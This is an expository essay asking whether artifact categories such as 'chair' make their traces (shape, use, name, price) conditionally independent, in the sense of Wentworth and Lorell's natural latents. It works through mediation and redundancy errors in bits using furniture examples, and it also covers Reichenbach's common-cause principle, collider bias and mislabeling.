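# Are the traces of an artifact category independent once the category is known?

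## What would it mean for a category to explain its traces?

An artifact is an object that people make for a purpose, such as a chair, a hammer or a bus. Its category leaves evidence in many places. For example, a wooden chair in a furniture shop has a seat at about knee height, a back and four legs. Customers turn round and lower themselves onto it. The shop's catalogue lists it under the word "chair", and the buyer's invoice shows a price. The shape, the way people sit, the word and the invoice are all traces, meaning observables that carry information about an artifact's category. An artifact's kind is its category alone, without the style, era or maker.

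The traces of an artifact category correlate with one another. Someone who finds only a chair's invoice can guess at its shape, and someone who sees only its shape can guess the word used for it in the catalogue. The obvious explanation, though perhaps not a complete one, is that these traces all result from the object being a chair. Suppose a buyer already knows that the object is a chair and then notices that its legs are carved. If the carving changes the price the buyer expects, then shape and price are related in a way that the category does not explain.

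*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out a theory of concepts that leave nothing of this kind unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell study how different minds could come to share concepts, and their standard examples are gases, dice and dogs. Whether chairs and tools meet the same standard is a separate question, which takes a little probability theory to answer.

### Latents and conditional independence

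A latent is a variable that people don't observe directly but posit to explain the variables they do observe. In an earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell define a latent Λ over observables X by a conditional distribution P(Λ | X), which gives the probability of each value of the latent for any values of the observables. In the furniture shop, this distribution would give the probability that the object is a chair, given the shape, the use, the word and the invoice. The definition doesn't require a hidden essence of chairhood in the wood, and two observers who agree completely about the traces can still posit different latents.

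Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if, for someone who knows Z, neither helps to predict the other:

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

*Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example in which X is a number from 1 to 8 and Y is a number from 1 to 4. All values are equally likely, and the only connection between the two numbers is that both are even or both are odd. Learning that X is 5 rules out 2 and 4 for Y, but it adds nothing about Y if we already know that both numbers are odd. Statisticians say that the parity, Z, screens off X from Y.

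The same example shows what a bit measures. One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The general measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). It comes to 3 bits for X, with its eight values, and 2 bits for Y, with its four. Independent variables would have a joint entropy of 5 bits, but the parity rule allows only 16 pairs, which makes 4 bits. The missing bit is the mutual information of X and Y:

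I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Once the parity is known, X has 2 bits of uncertainty left, Y has 1, and the pair has 3. The separate uncertainties add up to the joint uncertainty, so X and Y have no mutual information given the parity.

### Mediation and redundancy

Mediation is conditional independence with a latent in the place of Z. A latent Λ mediates between observables X₁, …, Xₙ if they are all independent of one another given Λ:

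P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · … · P(xₙ | λ)

Wentworth and Lorell's usual example is a die of unknown bias. A player who sees many sixes in the early rolls should expect more of them later, so the rolls correlate. The bias mediates between the rolls because, once the player knows it exactly, a run of sixes gives no reason to change predictions about later rolls.

A latent that recorded every detail of every observable would satisfy mediation trivially, since nothing would remain to predict. Redundancy rules out this extra detail by requiring that the latent can be recovered from each observable alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and so on, for some functions f₁, f₂, .... A latent that satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. It satisfies redundancy because a measurement of any one region gives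 the temperature of the whole, and mediation because the detailed motions of molecules in two well-separated regions are very nearly independent given the temperature. A natural latent holds all the information that the observables share and nothing else, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that this guarantees translation between the concepts of two observers who make the same predictions.

The die fits less neatly, because nobody can read its bias off a single roll. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, by Wentworth and Lorell, therefore distinguishes two strengths of redundancy. Under strong redundancy, each observable is enough on its own, as when a thermometer in any part of a bucket of still water gives the temperature. Under weak redundancy, the observables are still enough after any one of them is removed. For example, 999 rolls give practically the same estimate of the bias as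 1,000 do. Grouping observables into bundles and treating each bundle as one observable often turns weak redundancy into strong redundancy. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 each give a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is strongly redundant over those two bundles.

Some systems have no natural latent, so a plausible-looking concept can fail to be one. With only three flips of a biased coin, the bias still mediates between the flips, but nobody could recover it from one or two of them, and no other variable does better.

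### Measuring the failure in bits

No real category will satisfy either condition exactly, so the useful question is by how much it misses. For two traces, the mediation error is the mutual information that remains, on average, for someone who knows the latent:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = H(X₁ | Λ) + H(X₂ | Λ) − H(X₁, X₂ | Λ)

For more than two traces the corresponding quantity is the conditional total correlation, which Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, write as

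TC(X | Λ) = Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) − H(X | Λ)

It is zero exactly when the traces are independent given Λ, and for two traces it reduces to the formula above. The redundancy error, H(Λ | Xᵢ), is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one trace.

A category can have zero redundancy error and still fail to mediate between its traces. Suppose half of a warehouse's stock is identical hammers at £10 each and the other half is chairs. Half of the chairs have arms and cost £90, and the rest have no arms and cost £50. Shape and price then share 1.5 bits of information. The kind, chair or hammer, accounts for one of those bits, and the redundancy error is zero because either trace is enough to identify the kind. Among the hammers, shape and price share no further information. Among the chairs, the arms fix the price completely, which is a full bit, and because chairs are half of the stock,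 the mediation error averages half a bit. If the price followed the arms in only nine chairs out of ten, the mediation error would fall to about 0.27 bits. The die is the opposite case, since its bias mediates perfectly but a single roll hardly reveals it.

Total correlation grows with the number of traces, so a large figure can come from one neglected variable that many traces share. If ten features of a chair were all determined by whether it had arms, the conditional total correlation among the chairs would be 9 bits, although only one thing varied.

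The other property is that the latent, here the kind, can reduce the information any two traces share by at most its own entropy. A vocabulary of a thousand equally common kinds has an entropy of just under 10 bits. Two photographs of the same chair from different angles share far more than that, including the colour of the varnish and the scratches on the seat, which the word "chair" doesn't determine. Whether a kind mediates therefore depends on which traces one chooses and how finely one records them, and a test that recorded only "has a seat" and "people sit on it" would be very easy to pass.

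Redundancy errors depend just as heavily on the form of the condition. Wentworth and Lorell tested a system of normal distributions with a latent that mediated perfectly. The latent did poorly on the strong form, because a single observable revealed about 2.14 bits less about it than all the observables together. It did very well on the weak form, because leaving out one observable lost only 0.03 bits of that information.

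Social scientists have used the mediation condition since the 1960s. Lazarsfeld and Henry called it local independence, and Andrich (1991), in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, describes its role in their method. The analyst divides the people who took a test into classes so that, within each class, the answers to any two questions have zero correlation. The condition holds by construction, because the equations used to find the classes assume it. Ver Steeg and Galstyan also derive the latent variable from the data. Their algorithm searches for the variable that removes the most total correlation. When they ran it on about ten thousand people's ratings of fifty statements from a personality survey, it sorted the statements into exactly the five traits the designers had in mind. The word "chair", by contrast, came down through centuries of ordinary talk about furniture, and no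 step in that history ensured that the correlations among the traces of chairs would vanish.

### Two claims about dogs

Wentworth and Lorell make their case for everyday categories in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical essay whose main example is the dog. The essay contains two claims that are easy to confuse.

One interpretation concerns membership. The observables are a single animal's face, fur, genome, bark and collar, and the latent is whether the animal is a dog. Many of these features are separately enough to tell that it is a dog, which gives redundancy. On mediation, Wentworth and Lorell write that "lots of those properties should become independent once we know it's a dog."

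The other claim concerns the general properties of dogs, such as the usual number of legs or the typical genome. A single dog is a poor guide to these, since it might have lost a leg. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use large random sets of dogs, a thousand or ten thousand in each, as the observables. They argue that any such set gives a decent estimate of the general properties and that the sets are roughly independent given those properties. The latent here is a long list of statistics, rather than the yes or no of the membership claim.

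The two claims fit together in Wentworth and Lorell's account of how a mind might form categories. A standard clustering algorithm alternates between assigning objects to clusters and estimating each cluster's statistics, and they see a natural latent at each step. But the claims have different observables and different latents, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In *Interoperable High Level Structures*, they acknowledge that they have proposed two quite different models of what nouns refer to. In one, a noun's shared meaning depends on natural latent conditions over the different features of each object.

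That is the membership claim, which bears most directly on the chair in the shop. For artifacts, it means that an object's shape, use, name and sale record should be roughly independent for anyone who knows its kind. The idea is older than the mathematics of natural latents. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that, given that something is human, its speaking a language, wearing clothes and having ten fingers might all be independent, so that a person who never wears clothes would be no less likely to talk. He added that the assumption usually isn't quite true, but recommended it because it makes calculation much simpler.

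Wentworth and Lorell make a similar concession with the word "lots", which is necessary for the dog example. Among dogs, a tightly curled coat makes a poodle's muzzle more likely, so coat and muzzle remain correlated even once we know that the animal is a dog. A defender can fairly reply that a few such pairs do little harm to an approximate claim, but we would then need to know how many pairs of features stay correlated, and by how many bits. Wentworth and Lorell invite readers to take any example in the essay, find a subtlety that would spoil the proposed latent, and then look for another latent that handles it.

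The essay's wooden chair example serves a different purpose. The observables are the small parts of one chair. Anyone who knows the chair's geometry and the position of one leg can work out roughly where every other part is, and the remaining small vibrations are close to independent, so position and orientation form a natural latent over the parts at a given moment. The geometry is in turn a natural latent over the same chair at different times. This explains why a chair counts as one rigid object, but the explanation applies equally to an anvil or a fallen log, and it has no bearing on whether the category "chair" accounts for the correlation between an object's shape and its price.

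Wentworth and Lorell also use minivans and pickup trucks as an example of two clusters. They argue that manufacturers could change which clusters exist by building vehicles of intermediate design, but an observer cannot change them by relabelling the same data. This is a good answer to the worry that artifact categories are arbitrary, but it doesn't address whether a minivan's features are independent of one another within the minivan cluster.

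### Clusters across categories and within them

The best-known evidence that everyday categories correspond to something in the world comes from psychology. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that the attributes of real things do not occur independently. Creatures with feathers are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings, and objects that look like chairs are more likely than objects that look like cats to be good for sitting on.

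To find where such clusters lie, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of object at three levels of generality, for example furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They kept an attribute only if at least six of the 20 students who saw a given name had listed it, and seven judges then amended the lists. Furniture had no common attributes in the final lists, while chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7.0 and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged 7.8. Students also described the body movements they made when using these objects. Their descriptions had one movement in common for furniture, an average of 11.7 for chairs, tables and lamps, and 12.3 for the narrower kinds. Rosch and colleagues called the middle level basic because it is the most general level at which the members of a category have much in common.

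These results support redundancy. If most chairs share a set of attributes that other objects lack, a few of those attributes are enough to identify a chair. Rosch and colleagues made this connection through cue validity, the probability of a category given a particular cue. High cue validity goes with low redundancy error.

The results settle much less about mediation, because they count the attributes that members of a category have in common. An attribute that every chair has does not vary among chairs, so it cannot correlate with anything within the category. Residual dependence, the correlation that remains within a category, can come only from attributes that some chairs have and others lack, such as arms, carving or castors, which such a count leaves out. Looking like a chair correlates strongly with being good to sit on across things of all kinds, but among chairs that correlation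 could disappear or remain substantial.

The movements barely changed between chairs and kitchen chairs, which suggests that the use of a chair, at least as a student describes it, varies too little to correlate strongly with anything else. The attributes of vehicles, however, may be correlated. Cars, buses and trucks averaged 11.7 common attributes, while narrower kinds such as sports cars and city buses averaged 16.8. If the label "sports car" adds several attributes that cars in general lack, those attributes probably occur together among cars. Rosch and colleagues also describe the narrower categories as clusters of predictable attributes in their own right.

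Rosch and colleagues also came close to collecting the data needed to measure this. Two paid subjects each found 20 actual chairs, starting with the ones at home, and wrote down the attributes of each. Such lists could show which attributes vary together from chair to chair, but the researchers used them to check the students' lists, and so counted only the attributes that came up at least six times.

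## What depends on the answer?

Babies learn new words from a few examples. Seeing three chairs isn't enough to rule out every other meaning of "chair", so a child must already group furniture in much the way adults do before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell take this as evidence that people's concepts converge. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that identical predictions don't guarantee shared concepts. *Natural Latents* contains two theorems about when one observer's latent must be recoverable from another's.

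### A full explanation contains every redundant concept

Theorem 1 compares two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same traces. If Λ mediates between the traces and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′ without looking at the object again.

Two traces are enough to see why. Let X₁ be an object's shape and X₂ its price, and suppose we know the value of Λ. Shape and price are then independent, because Λ mediates. Because Λ′ is redundant, we can calculate it from the shape alone, as f₁(X₁), and from the price alone, as f₂(X₂). These two results are independent, since each depends on only one trace, but they are always equal, since both are Λ′. If Λ′ could still take more than one value, we could predict one result from the other, and they wouldn't be independent. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

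Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a flow of information. Shape and price can share information only through Λ. Since both contain Λ′, it must have passed through Λ.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ. The right side adds the mediation error of Λ to the redundancy errors of Λ′ for each trace. Wentworth and Lorell's proof attaches a copy of Λ′ to each trace, and each copy adds at most one redundancy error to the total. If neither redundancy error exceeds ε_red, the bound is ε_med + 2ε_red.

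Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one. The exception is a coin whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. For such a coin, the second batch leaves roughly one bit of doubt about the first median. The average redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this figure, since the first batch fixes its own median exactly.

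Wentworth and Lorell's *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" this way, as a conditional entropy close to zero. A low entropy also limits mistakes, because if ε bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most a fraction ε/2 of the time. Someone who knew the coin's bias would therefore get the median wrong at most 6% of the time. The theorem works in only one direction. Carol can get the median from the bias, but from a median of heads she can infer little more than that the bias is probably above one half.

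### Guaranteeing a translation

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two traces, and each has a latent that mediates between the traces. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. In Theorem 2, Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent.

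The "if" half is Theorem 1. For the "only if" half, suppose that Bob's latent is the full shape. It mediates between shape and price because someone who knows the shape can't learn any more about it from the price. Alice's latent must then be a function of the shape. Bob could also have used the price, so her latent must be a function of the price too, and that is the redundancy condition.

The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates because, as a reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out, a constant would otherwise pass. If Alice put every object into the single category "thing", Bob could translate her category perfectly but learn nothing from it.

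Both theorems are simplest when the traces determine the latent's value. Real labels may be partly random, as when two shop assistants give different names to the same low-backed seat. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this randomness matters little in principle. For any noisy latent over two traces, there is a noise-free one whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the original's. The multiple was 1,771 in the first proof and later work reduced it to 96, so a total error of 0.01 bits could still grow to almost a whole bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true multiple is near 2.

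### What "chair" keeps if it fails mediation

Suppose that "chair" fails mediation but satisfies redundancy, meaning that an object's shape, use and catalogue entry each reveal its kind. Theorem 1 still applies with the kind as Λ′, because it requires only redundancy of Λ′. The kind's mediation error does not appear in the bound. If another observer has any latent that mediates between the traces, that latent determines whether the object is a chair.

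Suppose Alice sorts the warehouse's hammers and chairs by kind, which leaves a mediation error of half a bit. Bob sorts them into hammers, £90 armchairs and £50 armless chairs. His latent mediates exactly, because each of his categories has one shape and one price. Armchairs and armless chairs are both chairs, so his latent also determines Alice's, and her mediation error does not affect the translation.

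Only two of the traces need to reveal the kind. An invoice that lists only a price may leave the kind open, but the result still holds if the shape and the catalogue word each settle it. Suppose the shape leaves 0.1 bits of doubt about the kind and the word leaves 0.05, while Bob's latent leaves 0.2 bits of shared information between shape and word. Someone who knows Bob's latent then has at most 0.35 bits of doubt about the kind, which is very little if there are a thousand kinds.

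Another reader of *Natural Latents* applied this one-way translation to people and AI systems. If the AI's latent mediates and the human's is only redundant, people could in principle work out the variable they care about from the AI's latent, without seeing the traces. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reveal even approximately, and that redundancy fails for these too.

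### What it loses

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediating latent determines it. A kind that fails mediation is part of every full explanation of the traces but isn't a full explanation itself. In the warehouse, the smallest full explanation is Bob's set of three categories, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the kind.

A mediating latent also determines every redundant variable, meaning any variable that can be worked out from each trace alone. The kind loses this property too. For example, you can tell whether a chair has arms from its shape alone or its price alone, but not from knowing only that it is a chair.

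For communication, the most important loss is that two observers may end up with different concepts. Two natural latents over the same traces determine each other, so Alice and Bob would have the same concept even if they called it by different names. This is not guaranteed for concepts that are only redundant. If Alice's concept is the kind and Bob's is the kind with its style, he can translate her "chair" but she can't translate his "Art Deco chair". If Bob's concept were the style alone, neither could translate the other's. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, for example, a customer who sorts drinks by colour points at a blue one, and a bartender who sorts them by alcohol content serves a pink one of the same strength.

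Theorem 1 limits how far apart the concepts can be. If we now let the kind be Λ, the bound becomes

H(Λ′ | kind) ≤ mediation error of the kind + 2ε_red

for any other redundant concept Λ′. In the warehouse, Alice's kind leaves half a bit of doubt about Bob's three categories, which is exactly its mediation error. If the mediation error of "chair" were a hundredth of a bit, no sharply redundant concept could add much to it. At 5 bits, Alice and Bob could share the word and still have very different concepts.

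Under exact redundancy, there is always one largest redundant variable that determines all the others, even if the kind isn't that variable. For two traces such as shape and price, we can find it by drawing a line between each shape and every price it can occur with. Each connected group of shapes and prices is one value of the variable. In the warehouse, these groups are Bob's three categories. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* gives this argument and warns that it doesn't extend easily to approximate redundancy.

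A small change can destroy exact redundancy. If a single armchair could sell for £50, that sale would join the two groups of chairs, and the arms would no longer be exactly redundant. The kind would still be exactly redundant, because hammers and chairs would still have no price in common. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives the example of a fair coin toss and a copy that is replaced by a fresh toss 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits, but only a constant is exactly redundant. Real categories will therefore be redundant only approximately, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* gives the trade-off between the two errors for normally distributed traces.

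### Do the premises hold?

Theorem 2 requires Alice and Bob to give exactly the same probability to every combination of traces. Real observers agree only roughly, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorems don't always hold in that case. Their counterexample, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, is a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. A working channel copies its input, and a faulty one outputs random bits that are independent of the input. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, giving a fault a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob is equally certain that it is faulty.

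Alice and Bob are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between two sets of predictions, so about 50 bits of evidence would turn Alice's view into Bob's. But their natural latents differ by a million bits, even though each satisfies both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent is the entire message, because she expects the output to repeat the input, while Bob's is empty, because he expects the two to have nothing in common. In the furniture trade, Alice would be nearly sure that the invoices record every detail of each chair, and Bob would be nearly sure that a software fault has filled them with random characters.

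Several readers doubted that realistic observers differ in this way. One suggested that a mind with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate latent for each and weigh the hypotheses against each other. Another pointed out that a single decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up their subject. These replies are persuasive for chairs, since Alice and Bob could settle their dispute by comparing one invoice with one chair. But the theorem is still missing, and nobody has shown how much everyday disagreement about furniture there can be before the guarantee fails.

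One of Wentworth and Lorell's partial repairs is to construct the latent by resampling, which means drawing a new value for each trace from its distribution given the others. In the million-bit example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the traces. They later proved a general bound for latents of this type, but they call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of traces grows.

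*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* instead considers a latent that is natural over a mixture of populations. If it stays natural as the proportions shift, it is approximately natural in each population, although the guarantee is weak for a population that makes up little of the mixture. This suggests testing the category "chair" on different mixtures of antique and flat-pack chairs. If knowing the category made the traces independent in only one mixture, the category would be a poor basis for translation between an antique dealer and a warehouse manager.

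Wentworth and Lorell also point to *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, which has a version of Theorem 1 that replaces probabilities with the lengths of the shortest programs that reproduce the data. Alice and Bob can then have different probabilities, but they must have the same data, already divided into the same individual drinks. Wentworth and Lorell call this division their "most egregious simplification" of the problem.

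The probabilistic theorems need a similar agreement about where one trace ends and another begins. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between two bundles, one with an object's shape and use and the other with its name and sale record. It then also mediates between the shape and the name, so Theorem 1 applies if both reveal the kind. But if only the shape and the use reveal the kind, Bob's latent need not include the kind, because both traces are in the same bundle. This is probably a minor problem for a chair and its invoice, which everyone treats as separate things. Shape and use are harder to separate, because the height of a seat is also the height at which people sit.

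It is less clear that any actual observer has a latent that mediates. The condition is easy to meet in one respect, because the traces need to be independent only within Bob's own model, and for two traces a complete record of the shape always qualifies. But if Bob has merely memorised the shape, Alice learns nothing from his latent that she couldn't learn by looking at the chair, so the guarantee is more valuable when his latent is compact.

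Suppose instead that Bob is another shopper, whose "chair" fails mediation just as Alice's does. Bob's mediation error now enters the bound, even though Alice's did no harm. With half a bit of error, Alice can't be sure that Bob's "chair" determines hers. They may well agree, but Theorem 1 doesn't explain why. For it to explain why children and adults agree about chairs, each would need a latent that accounts for the traces almost completely, even if the word "chair" doesn't name it.

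## How can traces stay correlated once the category is known?

A mediation error measures, in bits, how far a category fails to make its traces independent, but it doesn't explain why. If shape and price still share half a bit of information among the chairs in a warehouse, the cause might be a difference of style, a careless clerk, or a program that fills in the records from photographs. Each cause needs a different fix, and some of the fixes don't involve the concept "chair" at all.

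### Reichenbach's common-cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of where correlations come from in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Under his common-cause principle, two events are correlated only if one causes the other or a third event causes both. A common cause also screens off the two events from each other, so they are independent once we know whether it happened.

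The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) discusses Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose they eat tainted food one night in ten, and each falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights. Each is then ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. But among only the nights with tainted food, or only the nights without it, one actor's illness doesn't change the probability that the other is ill.

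If an object's kind were the only common cause of its traces, and no trace affected another, the kind would mediate in the same way. But something can mediate without being a common cause. A museum label that recorded the common cause perfectly would screen off the traces from one another just as well, although it didn't cause any of them. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against assuming that whatever screens off two events must be their common cause. Mediation is therefore a claim about probabilities, and a category could mediate without explaining how its members came to be as they are.

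The causal Markov condition, which researchers use to infer causes from data, is the modern successor of Reichenbach's principle. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and two traces can be correlated only if a path of arrows between them is open. Once an object's label is known, a path can stay open because one trace causes the other, or because both have a common cause that the label doesn't reveal. The arrows can also meet at a common effect, called a collider. A collider normally blocks the path, but knowing that the effect occurred opens it.

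The unrevealed common cause may be a separate variable, such as style, or the true kind of a mislabeled object. That makes four structures in all, and longer paths combine them.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose a dealer's chairs come in two equally common styles, country and modernist. Turned legs are typical of country chairs, and so is a price below £200, while modernist chairs usually have tubular legs and cost more. Each trace has an exception rate of 10%, and the exceptions are independent of each other. The graph is

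legs ← style → price

Everyone can see that the objects are chairs, so the kind is known, but the legs still help to predict the price. Both traces match the style in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of chairs, and both are exceptions in another 1%, so the legs and the price point to the same style 82% of the time. Before we look at the legs, the price band has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards it has

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.680 bits

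The legs and the price therefore share 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits given "chair".

This figure depends heavily on how closely the traces follow the style. With an exception rate of 5%, the two traces share about 0.55 bits. At 30%, they agree in 58% of chairs and share only about 0.02 bits, a correlation a buyer would hardly notice. A hidden style seriously weakens mediation only if at least two traces follow it fairly closely.

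The cause must also vary within the category. Every chair has to bear a sitter's weight, which affects both its legs and its joints, but because this cause is present in every chair, it can't produce a correlation between them.

Reichenbach's principle predicts this kind of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two events have two separate common causes, we should expect them to stay correlated when we know only one of the causes. It adds that when a common cause has many values, each exact value screens off the effects from each other, but a coarser description that merges several values generally doesn't. "Chair" merges country chairs with modernist ones, and dining chairs with deckchairs. We should therefore expect some residual dependence within a broad category unless we have a reason to think otherwise.

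How much correlation remains also depends on which chairs we examine. *Retrieving the Baby* (Price, 2026) gives the example of two rare diseases that both result from abnormalities on the Y chromosome. The diseases are correlated in the whole population, but a clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome would miss the correlation, because the common cause doesn't vary among its patients. Likewise, a shop that sells only modernist chairs would find that legs and price are independent. Its manager might conclude that "chair" mediates perfectly, although the category that makes them independent is "modernist chair".

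Time, like style, can keep traces correlated within a category. In an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, Venetian sea levels and London bread prices have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, although neither affects the other and they probably have no common cause. The Stanford entry replies that the years aren't independent draws from one stable distribution, so the pattern isn't a correlation in Reichenbach's sense. That reply defends Reichenbach's principle, but it doesn't make traces independent once the category is known. If chairs had become both wider and more expensive over two centuries, for unrelated reasons, anyone with undated records could use width to predict price.

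A richer latent variable can remove this kind of dependence. In the dealer's shop, adding style to kind would be enough, because the exceptions in that example are independent. Adding the date would be enough for the two centuries of records, as long as width and price were unrelated within each period.

### Membership decided by the traces

An outdoor shop might list a seat as a "camping chair" if it has at least two of three features: it folds, it weighs less than three kilograms, and it is made of fabric. Suppose that half of all seats on the market have each feature and that the three features are independent. The arrows now run the other way:

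folds → "camping chair" ← light

The eight combinations of features are equally common, and the four with at least two of the three features qualify. Two of these four are folding and light, one is folding but heavy, and one is light but doesn't fold. Three quarters of camping chairs therefore fold. Two thirds of the folding ones are light, while all of the non-folding ones are light because they need both of the other features to qualify.

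Each feature has an entropy of 0.8113 bits within the category, and the pair has 1.5 bits, so the two features share

0.8113 + 0.8113 − 1.5 ≈ 0.123 bits

Among camping chairs, the correlation coefficient between any two of the features is −1/3. Other seats show the same dependence, because a seat with one feature can't have another without becoming a camping chair.

Someone who had never heard of camping chairs would find the features independent, with a mediation error of zero. Learning the category makes them dependent. Statisticians call this collider bias, a form of selection bias.

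Price, whose paper is mainly about quantum mechanics, stresses that correlations from selection fall outside Reichenbach's principle, because they need neither a common cause nor an influence of one variable on the other. They don't even need a physical process, since selection can create a correlation by logic alone. For example, we can pair the successive decimal digits of π and e, and assume that odd and even digits are equally common and independent between the two numbers. If we keep only the positions where the digits aren't both odd, an odd digit of π guarantees an even digit of e, and the two parities share about 0.25 bits of information.

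Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a latent allows a category to exist before the traces or people to infer it from them afterwards. People usually infer even good categories from features, so we need to know how much harm the inference does.

The rule creates little correlation if the features already cluster. Suppose that manufacturers design half of all seats for camping, and that each of the three features appears in 90% of these and in 10% of the rest, independently of the other two. If the shop applies the same rule as before, any two features of its "camping chairs" share only 0.013 bits, about a tenth of the earlier figure. Most seats that qualify have all three features, so one feature seldom has to make up for the lack of another. Rosch and colleagues found that the attributes of everyday objects do cluster, which suggests that this source of correlation is a minor problem for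 "chair". It could be a larger one for categories that officials or retailers impose on features with little natural connection.

Selection can also happen after people have assigned the category. Price describes Second World War bombers that returned with damage in some places but almost none in others, because bombers hit in those other places hadn't returned. Similarly, if a chair survives for two centuries either because it is sturdy or because its owners prize it, then sturdiness and prestige will be negatively correlated among the surviving chairs, even if they were independent when the chairs were new. A collection of antiques could then fail a test of mediation that the original population would have passed.

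Adding style or maker to the latent doesn't help in the outdoor shop example, because in its first version the features are independent of everything else. A latent that recorded which feature was missing would work, but only by copying the traces. It is better to change the label, for example by listing a seat as a camping chair if its manufacturer designed it for camping.

### An imperfect label

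Stools and side tables are easy to confuse, because both are small pieces of furniture with a flat top. Imagine a house-clearance firm whose stock is half stools and half side tables. The stools are usually low and the tables usually tall, with 10% exceptions in each case. People sit on 90% of the stools and put things on the other 10%, while for the tables these figures are reversed. A clerk labels each piece and gets 10% of them wrong. All these exceptions and mistakes are independent, so the true kind mediates perfectly between height and use. The graph is

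height ← true kind → use

with a separate arrow from the true kind to the clerk's label.

Now take the pieces with the label "stool", 90% of which really are stools. Both traces point to a stool with probability

0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73

and both point to a table with probability

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

Each of the two mixed cases also has probability 0.09. Height and use each have an entropy of 0.680 bits, and the pair has 1.269 bits. Height and use therefore share 0.680 + 0.680 − 1.269 = 0.091 bits given the label.

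Traces can stay correlated because each one is evidence about whether the clerk labelled the piece correctly. If a piece labelled "stool" turns out to be tall, the chance that it is really a table rises from 10% to 50%, so the chance that its owner puts things on it also rises, from 18% to 50%.

Without any label, height and use would share 0.320 bits, the same as legs and price in the two-style example. The clerk's label removes about 72% of this dependence, leaving 0.091 bits. Halving the clerk's error rate to 5% would reduce the remainder to 0.037 bits, and an error rate of 1% would reduce it to about 0.003.

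Epidemiologists have long studied the same arrangement. They often want to know whether a treatment affects an outcome when they have only an imperfect measurement of a hidden common cause of both. Sander Greenland argued in 1980 that adjusting for the measurement gives a result between the unadjusted one and the true one. Peña (2021), in *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, identifies conditions under which the adjusted result is closer to the truth when treatment, cause and measurement each have two values. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) describes Greenland's view as conventional wisdom that many later proofs support under certain assumptions. Adjusting for the label in the furniture example gives the in-between result Greenland would expect, but this may not happen when the label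 is for a kind with many values.

An imperfect label also makes statistical significance a poor test of mediation. Social scientists often argue that one measure predicts an outcome even after they control for another. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that the usual methods of testing such claims can produce false positives at rates that in some cases approach 100%. The rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures. A database of a million furniture records with fairly good labels has both properties, so it would almost certainly show a significant correlation between height and use among its "stools", even if the true kind mediated perfectly. The researcher would need to compare the size of the correlation with what label errors could produce.

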